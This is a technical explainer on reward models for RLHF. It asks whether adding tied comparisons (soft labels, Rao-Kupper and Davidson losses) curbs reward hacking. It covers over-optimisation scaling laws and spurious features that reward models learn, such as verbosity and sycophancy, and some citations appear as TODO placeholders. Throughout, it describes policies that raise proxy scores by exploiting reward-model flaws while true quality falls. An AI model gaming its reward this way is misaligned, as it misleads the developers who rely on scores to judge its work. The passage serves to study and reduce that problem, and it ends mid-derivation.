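# Training reward models on tied as well as won comparisons: does it reduce reward hacking?

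## Reward models, tied comparisons and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that gives a response a score, a single number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers train it on preference data, usually records of which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator preferred. The score then serves as the reward for training a second model, the policy, which generates the text, images or video that users see. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), RLHF began with problems whose goals are hard to specify and became widely known through the release of ChatGPT.

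A reward model's score is only an estimate, and a policy can learn to raise it by exploiting the model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Most preference data consist of win-lose pairs, in which one response is labeled better. As a proposed remedy, some developers add win-tie pairs, in which both responses are good and are labeled equal. They want a reward model that scores all good responses alike and so gives the policy fewer errors to exploit.

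### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and a language model writes two answers, A and B. An annotator marks A as better. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. It scores each answer separately, say 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

To compare these scores with the annotator's choice, developers need a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an item is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the rule becomes

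$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference $r_A - r_B$ is the margin. In the example the margin is 0.8, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning. The training loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

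$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

The loss here is 0.37. If the annotator had preferred B, it would have been 1.17. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over many thousands of such pairs. A margin of 3 lowers the loss to 0.05, but no margin lowers it to zero, so a win-lose pair always pushes its two scores further apart, though more weakly as the margin grows.

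The loss depends only on the margin. If every score rises by 5, A has 6.2 and B has 5.4, but the margin, the probability and the loss don't change. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and researchers fix the zero point by convention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an early paper that trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons. It rescaled the learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread.

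### How preferences train the policy

During training, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, including text unlike anything in the preference data, where the score is least reliable. Developers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, which grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.

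Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. It uses a second trained network, the value function, to predict how much reward to expect. The amount by which a response does better or worse than expected is its advantage, $A$. With $\rho$ as the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample, PPO maximises

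$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, but the incentive to change the probability further disappears once it has moved past the limit ε in the desired direction. In PPO-based RLHF, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token before computing the advantage.

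Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without the value function. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the advantage of response $i$ is its group-normalised score:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

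Every token of the response receives this same advantage, and the rest of the objective resembles PPO's. The KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss. Lambert observes that many adaptations for reasoning tasks have since switched it off.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

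where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, π the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. In place of a score it has β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. The coefficient β does the work of the KL penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The pairs may come from a fixed dataset or, in online DPO, from the current policy, with a judge model labelling fresh pairs as training goes on.

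### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

As training moves a policy further from its starting point, the reward model's score, which is a proxy for quality, and the true quality of the responses both rise at first. Later, in the stage called over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. The policy is then reward hacking, which means it earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model rather than by producing better responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the proxy score alone cannot reveal the problem, because it keeps rising.

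Drawing the true curve takes a great many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got round the expense with a synthetic set-up that others have copied since. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and on these the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The gold score rose and then fell in both cases. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

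$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β (unrelated to the β of DPO) depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve gold scores and acted like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the winner, so the curves describe reward models trained on forced choices.

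Whether optimisation lowers true quality depends on the kind of error in the proxy. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of the optimisation goes into selecting for noise, in proportion to the noise's share of the total variance, but expected true quality still rises whenever the score does. For true quality to fall as the score rises, there must be something else, such as errors that grow in the responses towards which training pushes the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which the proxy is wrong by the same constant everywhere. Such a proxy ranks every response correctly, so picking the best of any number of samples causes no systematic decline.

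The 2022 experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, but its main finding has held up on newer systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-type methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from written grading criteria. In its medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model reduced overoptimization from round to round, but the gains began to flatten after three rounds.

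Adding more data of the same kind helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised it by less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well (99.0% of the variance explained, against 99.2%), but under either fit large gains require far more data. The study covers best-of-n and a mathematical idealisation of KL-penalised training, and did not update any policy.

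A more accurate judge does not necessarily produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies by online DPO, with language models as judges. On a fixed set of pairs, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered at once. Yet the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained under a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. The gold model was itself a learned judge, and when a different learned judge compared 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred those from the answer-at-once side in only 42, so it remains unclear which type of judge is better for training. The case for caution about held-out accuracy is stronger, because even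 among reasoning judges, one from earlier in training with 79.2% accuracy worked better than a later one with 82.3%.

### Where ties come from and what developers do with them

Some ties arise because annotators see no difference between two responses. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, found that 29.4% of conversations ended in a tie in a public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Ties are most frequent between models of similar strength. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) put the median tie rate at 11.4% across pairs of Arena models and 21.1% across closely matched pairs.

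Other ties come from automatic labelling. In UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, *TODO* found identical quality scores in 17.0% of pairs. When two programs both pass or both fail the same tests, the results cannot distinguish them. A language model acting as judge can also produce a tie if it prefers whichever response comes first, because its verdicts from the two orderings cancel out.

Many projects never record ties because they force a choice between the two responses. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that annotation guidelines typically exclude ties and that no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties existed at the time. The Arena figures seem to conflict with the second claim, but they come from a public website rather than paid annotation under guidelines. Aouad and colleagues also forced a choice, picking a winner at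 random whenever the gold model gave two responses exactly the same score.

The other common treatment is to discard ties. Raychev and colleagues dropped pairs on which the judge's two verdicts cancelled out. For *EditScore* (2025), a project on reward models for image editing, annotators sorted sets of five images into tiers of equal quality, and only images from different tiers were paired. If one image is in the top tier, two are in the middle and two are at the bottom, eight of the ten possible pairs remain. *EditScore* used the resulting 3,072 pairs to test reward models, not to train them, but developers who build training pairs from rankings must also decide whether to keep ties.

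The modern method of training reward models on comparisons has included ties from the start. Christiano and colleagues showed people two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and let them prefer one, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The preferred clip got a training target of 1 and the other 0, while clips judged equally good got 0.5 each. The researchers left out pairs that people could not compare. In a footnote about simulated annotators for Atari games, where both clips often earned nothing, they wrote that ties are still quite informative for the reward model as long as there are not too many of them, but gave no measurement to support this.

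OpenAI did the same with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. Raters could call one answer better, worse or equally good overall, and a tie became a soft label of 50% (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). OpenAI trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons. Later researchers have sometimes had to create ties in order to study them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives a tie its own probability. For lack of human-labelled ties, it used a language model to mark them in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

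An "equally good" button also covers two equally bad responses, such as the Atari clips that earned nothing. Collecting only win-tie pairs requires a form with more options. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes one, designed for auditing answers rather than training a reward model. The form offers "Tie" for responses of equal merit and a separate option for pairs in which both are wrong or the annotator cannot judge.

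In the two early projects, Christiano and colleagues relied on fresh human feedback during training to stop the agent from exploiting the learned reward, and Nakano and colleagues relied on a KL penalty. Neither project presented ties as a protection against reward hacking. The idea that win-tie pairs protect a reward model is newer, and its main experimental support comes from SoliReward, a December 2025 paper on video generation.

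## How a tie enters the loss function

The Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities only to a win and a loss. To train on tied pairs, developers can keep this model and set the target for a tie halfway between a win and a loss, or switch to a model that includes a tie as a third outcome. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the halfway target, as the Atari and WebGPT projects did earlier. Several other groups chose the third outcome. The choice affects how strongly training pulls two tied scores together, and it can also affect training on win-lose pairs.

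### The soft-label loss

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the margin of a pair, and let μ be the training target, the probability that the label gives to a win for A. The loss is

$$L(d) = -\mu \log \sigma(d) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-d).$$

With μ = 1 this is the ordinary loss for a win-lose pair that A won. A tie has μ = 0.5, the soft label, and the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) = -\tfrac12 \log\big[\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)\big] = \log\big(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}\big) = \log\big(2\cosh(d/2)\big).$$

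The middle step uses the identity $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d) = 1/(e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2})^2$. The loss is symmetric around $d = 0$, where it reaches its minimum of log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum is above zero because a model that gives each side a 50% chance has a loss of log 2 on any single comparison.

The derivative of the loss determines how hard a pair acts on its two scores:

$$L_{\text{tie}}'(d) = \tfrac12\tanh(d/2) = \sigma(d)-\tfrac12.$$

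The gradient of the tie loss is positive when A has the higher score, so training lowers A's score and raises B's until the two are equal. The gradient grows with the gap but never exceeds 0.5. For a win-lose pair in the right order, the gradient pushing the scores apart has size $\sigma(-d)$, which falls from 0.5 toward zero as the margin $d$ grows. At a margin of 4, the gradient is 0.48 for a tied pair and 0.018 for a correctly ordered win-lose pair, about 27 times smaller. The two are equal in size at a margin of log 3, or about 1.10.

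The loss terms for wins and ties usually act on different pairs, since win-lose pairs push the scores of good and bad responses apart and win-tie pairs pull the scores of good responses together. The terms interact because one network produces all the scores. For example, if a spurious feature raises the scores of some good responses, ties between responses with and without the feature can shrink its weight.

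For small margins the tie loss is approximately

$$L_{\text{tie}}(d) \approx \log 2 + \frac{d^2}{8}.$$

Suppose developers draw both members of each tied pair independently at random from a set of good responses whose scores have variance $V$. The average squared difference between the two scores is $2V$, so the average loss on tied pairs is about $\log 2 + V/4$. Training on these pairs therefore amounts to adding a penalty of about $V/4$, which is why Lian and colleagues describe the tie term as a regulariser. They used 350,000 win-lose pairs and 150,000 win-tie pairs, so ties made up 30% of the data and the penalty in the average loss over all pairs is about $0.075V$.

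The approximation overstates the penalty for large gaps. At a margin of 4, the quadratic term would add 2.0 to the loss, but the true increase is 1.33, and beyond that the loss grows almost linearly. The loss therefore penalises extreme scores less than a true variance penalty would. If both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt, the loss penalises only the spread within each prompt. Lian and colleagues also paired videos from different prompts, which evens out the average scores of good videos across prompts as well.

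### Coin flips instead of soft labels

A developer could also pick a random winner for each tie and train on it as an ordinary win-lose pair. If A wins the coin flip, the derivative of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 1$, and if B wins, it is $\sigma(d)$. The average of the two is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d)-1\big] + \tfrac12\,\sigma(d) = \sigma(d)-\tfrac12,$$

exactly the derivative under the soft label. When Aouad and colleagues picked random winners for exact ties in their scaling study, they were in expectation training on soft labels.

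Labelling a tie by coin flip adds noise, because each flip makes the derivative 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, whatever the margin. With enough data these errors cancel, but a network trained on the same flipped label over several passes can start to memorise it and score the two tied responses differently.

### Giving the tie its own probability

Two statistical models from the 1960s and 1970s extend Bradley-Terry to three outcomes. Rao and Kupper started in 1967 from the limits of perception. In their model a judge perceives the true margin plus random noise and declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

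$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha).$$

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this form is an ordered logit with symmetric cutpoints. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, ties have zero probability, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Davidson started in 1970 from a rule about choices instead. He required that the odds of A beating B stay at $e^{d}$, as in Bradley-Terry, and that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The result, with a tie parameter ν, is

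$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+2\nu}.$$

For two responses with equal scores, the probability of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$ under Rao-Kupper and $\nu/(1+\nu)$ under Davidson. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that evenly matched responses tie half the time. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a video reward model with an empirically chosen θ = 5, which implies that evenly matched responses tie two-thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), also on video generation, uses Rao-Kupper with θ = 5 too.

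For the two answers about the blue sky, with a margin of 0.8, Bradley-Terry gave A a 69% chance of winning. Under Rao-Kupper with θ = 3, A wins 43% of the time, B wins 13%, and 44% of comparisons are ties. Under Davidson with ν = 1, the figures are 36%, 16% and 48%. The odds of A winning rather than B are 2.2 to 1 under both Bradley-Terry and Davidson, but 3.3 to 1 under Rao-Kupper. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, considers it an advantage of Davidson's model that adding ties does not distort the comparison of wins and losses.

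Taking minus the logarithm of the tie probability and differentiating gives the pull that each model exerts on a tied pair:

$$\text{Davidson: } \frac{\sinh(d/2)}{2\,[\cosh(d/2)+\nu]}, \qquad \text{Rao-Kupper: } \sigma(d+\alpha)-\sigma(\alpha-d).$$

As ν goes to zero, Davidson's pull approaches ½ tanh(d/2), the pull of the soft label. As θ goes to one, and α therefore to zero, Rao-Kupper's pull approaches $2\sigma(d)-1$, which is twice as strong. The factor of two arises because the Rao-Kupper loss includes the full logarithm of $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, whereas the soft-label loss includes only half of it. The tie probability approaches zero in both limits, but this adds only a constant to the loss and does not affect the derivative.

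The extra parameter also changes the loss on win-lose pairs. Under Rao-Kupper, the loss for a win is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, so the winner has to lead by α more to reach the same loss as without the parameter. Davidson's model has no such shift, but its gradient shrinks more slowly as the lead grows. In both models, a moderate lead still leaves a sizeable chance of a tie, so an observed win is evidence for a larger lead. The following values come from the formulas above.

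| Loss | Tie pull at d = 1 | Tie pull at d = 4 | Win-lose push at d = 1 | Win-lose push at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.052 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 5 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.084 |

The Rao-Kupper loss pulls tied scores together most strongly, but it also pushes winning and losing scores apart more strongly than the soft-label loss does. A network trained with it can therefore score tied responses close together and winners far above losers.

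Comparing the losses at the same margin is slightly unfair to Davidson's model, because its scores settle on a different scale. The Elo system for rating chess players counts a draw as half a win, which is the soft label of 0.5 under another name. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, looked for the probability model behind this practice. They squared the identity $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$ and read off three outcomes:

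$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d)^2.$$

Suppose A and B play two independent Bradley-Terry games and tie when each wins one. The negative log-likelihood of each outcome is then twice its soft-label loss, up to an additive constant, so minimizing either gives the same scores. This is Davidson's model with ν = 1 and margins twice as large. The soft-label loss therefore corresponds to a proper model of wins, losses and ties, with the tie parameter fixed so that evenly matched responses tie half the time.

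Szczecinski and Djebbi consider that fixed rate unrealistic for sports and propose a version of Elo that adjusts to the actual frequency of draws. The objection applies less to SoliReward, whose developers created the ties themselves by pairing good videos. The share of ties in such a dataset is a design decision, so there is no natural rate for the model to match.

### What forced choices do to the margins

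*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* makes the main theoretical case for treating ties as a third outcome. Its theorem is about the margin, which the paper calls preference strength, and rests on three assumptions. First, annotators who can declare ties follow the Rao-Kupper model with a true margin $\Delta^*$ and a fixed θ. Second, annotators who cannot declare ties choose at random whenever they would have declared one. Third, the developer has unlimited data and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the forced choices perfectly.

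Under these assumptions A wins a forced choice with probability $P(A \text{ wins}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$. Setting this equal to $\sigma(\hat\Delta)$ and solving for the fitted margin $\hat\Delta$ gives

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta^* + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta^*}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta\, e^{-\Delta^*}}.$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta^*$, so the fitted margin is too small, but the order of the two responses never changes. The error never exceeds $\log\big((1+\theta^2)/2\theta\big)$, which is 0.51 for θ = 3 and 0.96 for θ = 5. With θ = 5, a true margin of 2 shrinks to 1.30, and small margins shrink proportionally more, by about 44%.

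Training a Bradley-Terry model on soft labels of 0.5 shrinks the margins as much as coin flips do, because the two have the same expected loss. Discarding ties can have the opposite effect. If annotators follow Rao-Kupper with θ = 5 and the developer keeps only the decisive comparisons, the model learns a margin of 3.12 when the true margin is 2. If annotators follow Davidson's model, the learned margin stays at 2, because the odds of winning versus losing do not depend on the tie rate.

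The formula is exact only when each response appears in a single comparison. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, again with θ = 5. The formula gives fitted margins of 0.58 for each of these pairs and 1.30 between A and C. No three scores can satisfy all three margins, since the first two add up to 1.17. A real reward model can only approximate them, so the theorem describes the direction of the error better than its size.

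The assumption that annotators choose at random between equally good answers may also fail. They might favour the longer answer, and the forced labels would then contain a consistent preference for length that the theorem doesn't account for.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* checked the theorem in a simulation with a randomly generated true reward. Networks trained with the Rao-Kupper loss came closer to the true margins than networks trained with Bradley-Terry, by an average of 0.021 for θ = 2, 0.024 for θ = 5 and 0.035 for θ = 10. These differences are in the direction that the theorem implies, but they are small.

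The paper also proposes a correction for datasets without ties, but the correction seems to work in the wrong direction. As printed, the algorithm treats the network's margin as the shrunken one, computes the larger true margin from it, and puts this into the Bradley-Terry loss. A network that minimised this loss would learn margins that had been shrunk twice. To recover the true margin, the algorithm would have to apply the shrinking formula to the network's output before computing the loss.

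### Labels for any strength of preference

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) defend the simpler loss and extend it beyond ties. They let the target μ take any value from 0 to 1, so that "slightly better" could be labeled 0.75. The derivative of the loss is then σ(d) − μ, so training on a pair stops changing its scores when the predicted probability equals the label.

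They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A, a condition they call the wisdom of the crowd. If 80% of people prefer A and the labels can be 0, 0.5 or 1, annotators could meet this condition by giving a 1 in 60% of cases and a 0.5 in the other 40%. Any two labelling schemes that meet the condition have the same expected loss, which generalises the result about coin flips.

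Finer labels help when data are limited. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that their loss has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of the loss for win-lose labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on training data will carry over to new data.

In their first experiment, the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true preference probabilities. They converted these into coarser and finer labels and trained two small reward models on them, five times each. On RewardBench, a public test set that differed from the training data, adding a tie label raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 76.7% to 80.2% and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 82.4% to 85.8%. Accuracy on data similar to the training set hardly changed.

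A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama: accuracy on similar data | Llama: RewardBench | Gemma: accuracy on similar data | Gemma: RewardBench | Gemma: loss against true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 0.58 |
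| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 0.69 |

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that including a certain proportion of ties in the training data improves reward models. The gains are small on data similar to the training set, and RewardBench shows no consistent trend. The loss changed far more. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and the models trained only on ties reached this value. The Gemma model trained without ties ranked 93.6% of pairs correctly, but its loss was nine times higher than this baseline because its score margins were far too large. Making ties a quarter of the training data corrected most of this overconfidence.

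Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against three-outcome models on practical grounds. Such a model needs an extra parameter, and one with five levels of preference would need two more. They also see no use for an exact tie probability, since policy training needs only the score. Their objection reflects a disagreement about what the score should measure. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* treats the true margin as a quantity in the annotator's mind that forced choices understate. Liu, Pan and colleagues want the score to reproduce the share of people who prefer A, and in their view a score that does so has no bias to correct. Neither paper derives its loss from a requirement that the score hold up when a policy is optimised against it.

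### Label smoothing and margin losses

Two other common changes to the loss also control margins, but they act on win-lose pairs. Label smoothing replaces the winner's target of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. The loss is then lowest at a margin of $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$, which is 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and training shrinks larger margins towards it. This limits the gap between good and bad responses, but two good responses that are never compared with each other can still have quite different scores, as long as each scores above its own losing response by about that margin.

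A margin loss demands a larger lead. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, write it as

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m),$$

where $m$ is the required margin. It can be a constant or vary from pair to pair with the strength of the preference. Since annotators give inconsistent ratings of strength, Chittepu and colleagues ask them which of two preferences is stronger, and use the current margin of the weaker one as $m$ for the stronger one.

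The Rao-Kupper loss for a win is a margin loss with $m = \alpha$, which is 1.10 for θ = 3 and 1.61 for θ = 5. Rao-Kupper also has a term for ties, which a margin loss lacks. Developers can also combine a margin with soft-label ties. Lian and colleagues list a reward margin of 3.0 among their training settings, although their printed loss doesn't include it. If they subtracted it from the reward difference in each win-lose pair, the gradient pushing the two rewards apart at a difference of 4 would be 0.27 instead of 0.018.

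### Two good responses or two bad ones

All of these tie losses depend only on the margin, so the formulas do not distinguish win-tie pairs from lose-tie pairs. The two kinds of pair differ in whether the tied responses are actually equal.

For SoliReward, annotators judged one video at a time and passed or failed it on criteria such as deformed bodies. Lian and colleagues treated any two passing videos as tied and ranked every passing video above every failing one. They did not treat two failing videos as tied, because one might show a slightly odd hand and the other a melting face, and a tie label would teach the reward model to ignore that difference. Tying failing videos could also weaken the signal for a policy that still produces mostly bad videos, since it can improve only if the less flawed ones score higher than the rest.

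*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* uses ties of both kinds to train its video reward model. Its annotators watched two videos side by side and chose "A wins", "Ties" or "B wins", so a tie between two bad videos was a direct judgment that they were about equally bad. Lian and colleagues' objection applies instead to ties inferred from two separate verdicts, and they limit it to their own way of collecting data.

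SoliReward also infers its win-tie pairs, so they need justification. Lian and colleagues propose asking whether two videos that both pass have the same quality or differ only negligibly. For a defect that is either present or absent, the answer may be yes. If a pass only means that a video cleared a subjective threshold, one passing video may be clearly better than another, and they advise against building ties. The verdicts are also imperfect. When five annotators judged the same videos, their raw agreement was 77%, so some win-tie pairs probably contain a video that another annotator would have failed.

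## Why win-lose pairs teach spurious features, and what ties change in theory

Every win-lose pair in SoliReward's data matches a passing video with a failing one. The loss falls whenever the passing video's score rises relative to the failing video's, and no term compares two passing videos. Lian and colleagues conclude that a reward model can score some passing videos far above others of the same quality, for instance because they share a spurious feature. A policy trained on these scores would shift towards producing videos like the high-scoring ones.

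Suppose a failing video scores 0 and two equally good videos score 3 and 9. The two win-lose pairs have losses of 0.049 and 0.0001, so they do not penalize the gap of 6 between the good videos. Lowering the higher score to 3 would slightly raise the loss. A win-tie pair made from the two good videos has a loss of 3.00, compared with a minimum of 0.69. A tie is also a tighter constraint than a win, because it requires two scores to be equal, whereas a wide range of network weights can make one score exceed another.

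This argument shows that uneven scores are possible, but not that training produces them, since a reward model that scored all good videos alike could fit the win-lose pairs equally well. It also doesn't explain why the extra score would go to spurious features rather than to real quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) names verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as features that go with human preferences in training data and that reward models exploit. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) derives when preference training gives weight to such features and how ties reduce that weight.

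### A linear model of preference training

Moya and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and treat the reward model's score as a weighted sum of them. The features that determine a response's quality are causal, and the rest are spurious. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only a response's spurious features would not change people's preferences. An ideal model would therefore give every spurious feature a weight of zero.

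The derivation uses DPO with a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. The results also apply to reward models with a linear score, which are the special case where β is 1 and the reference model's weights are all zero.

Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. For each win-lose pair, let $x_c$ be the winner's quality minus the loser's, and let $x_s$ be the same difference in length. With $w_c$ and $w_s$ as the weights that training adds to those of the reference model, the loss for the pair is

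$$L = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\,(w_c x_c + w_s x_s).$$

In general no formula gives the weights that minimise the average of this loss. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that the scaled margin $z$ stays well below 1 in size, which lets them replace $\sigma(z)$ by $\tfrac12 + z/4$. The average gradient then becomes linear in the weights, and setting it to zero gives two equations:

$$S_{cc}w_c + S_{cs}w_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,a_c, \qquad S_{cs}w_c + S_{ss}w_s = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,a_s.$$

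Here $a_c$ and $a_s$ are the averages of $x_c$ and $x_s$ over all pairs. The second moments $S_{cc}$, $S_{ss}$ and $S_{cs}$ are the averages of $x_c^2$, $x_s^2$ and $x_c x_s$.

The same equations describe a least-squares fit whose weights bring each winner's lead as close as possible to the constant $2/\beta$. Under this approximation, training gives length a weight whenever that makes the leads more even across pairs, even if length is unrelated to quality.

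### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Solving the two equations for the spurious weight gives

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{S_{cc}\,a_s - S_{cs}\,a_c}{S_{cc}S_{ss}-S_{cs}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues call the term with $a_s$ mean spurious bias. It arises when winners are longer than losers on average, and it acts from the first training step, when the gradient on the length weight is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}a_s$.

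They call the term with $S_{cs}$ correlation leakage. It arises when differences in quality and length are correlated across pairs, which can happen even if winners and losers have the same average length. Suppose that clear winners tend to be longer than their opponents and narrow winners tend to be shorter. A negative weight on length then makes the winners' score margins more equal, so the model learns to penalise length although no annotator objected to it.

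The spurious weight is generically nonzero if either the mean bias or the correlation is nonzero (their Theorem 4.1). "Generically" means that the exceptions, where the two terms cancel exactly, form a set of measure zero, so data with randomly drawn statistics would almost never fall into it.

A rearrangement shows when they cancel:

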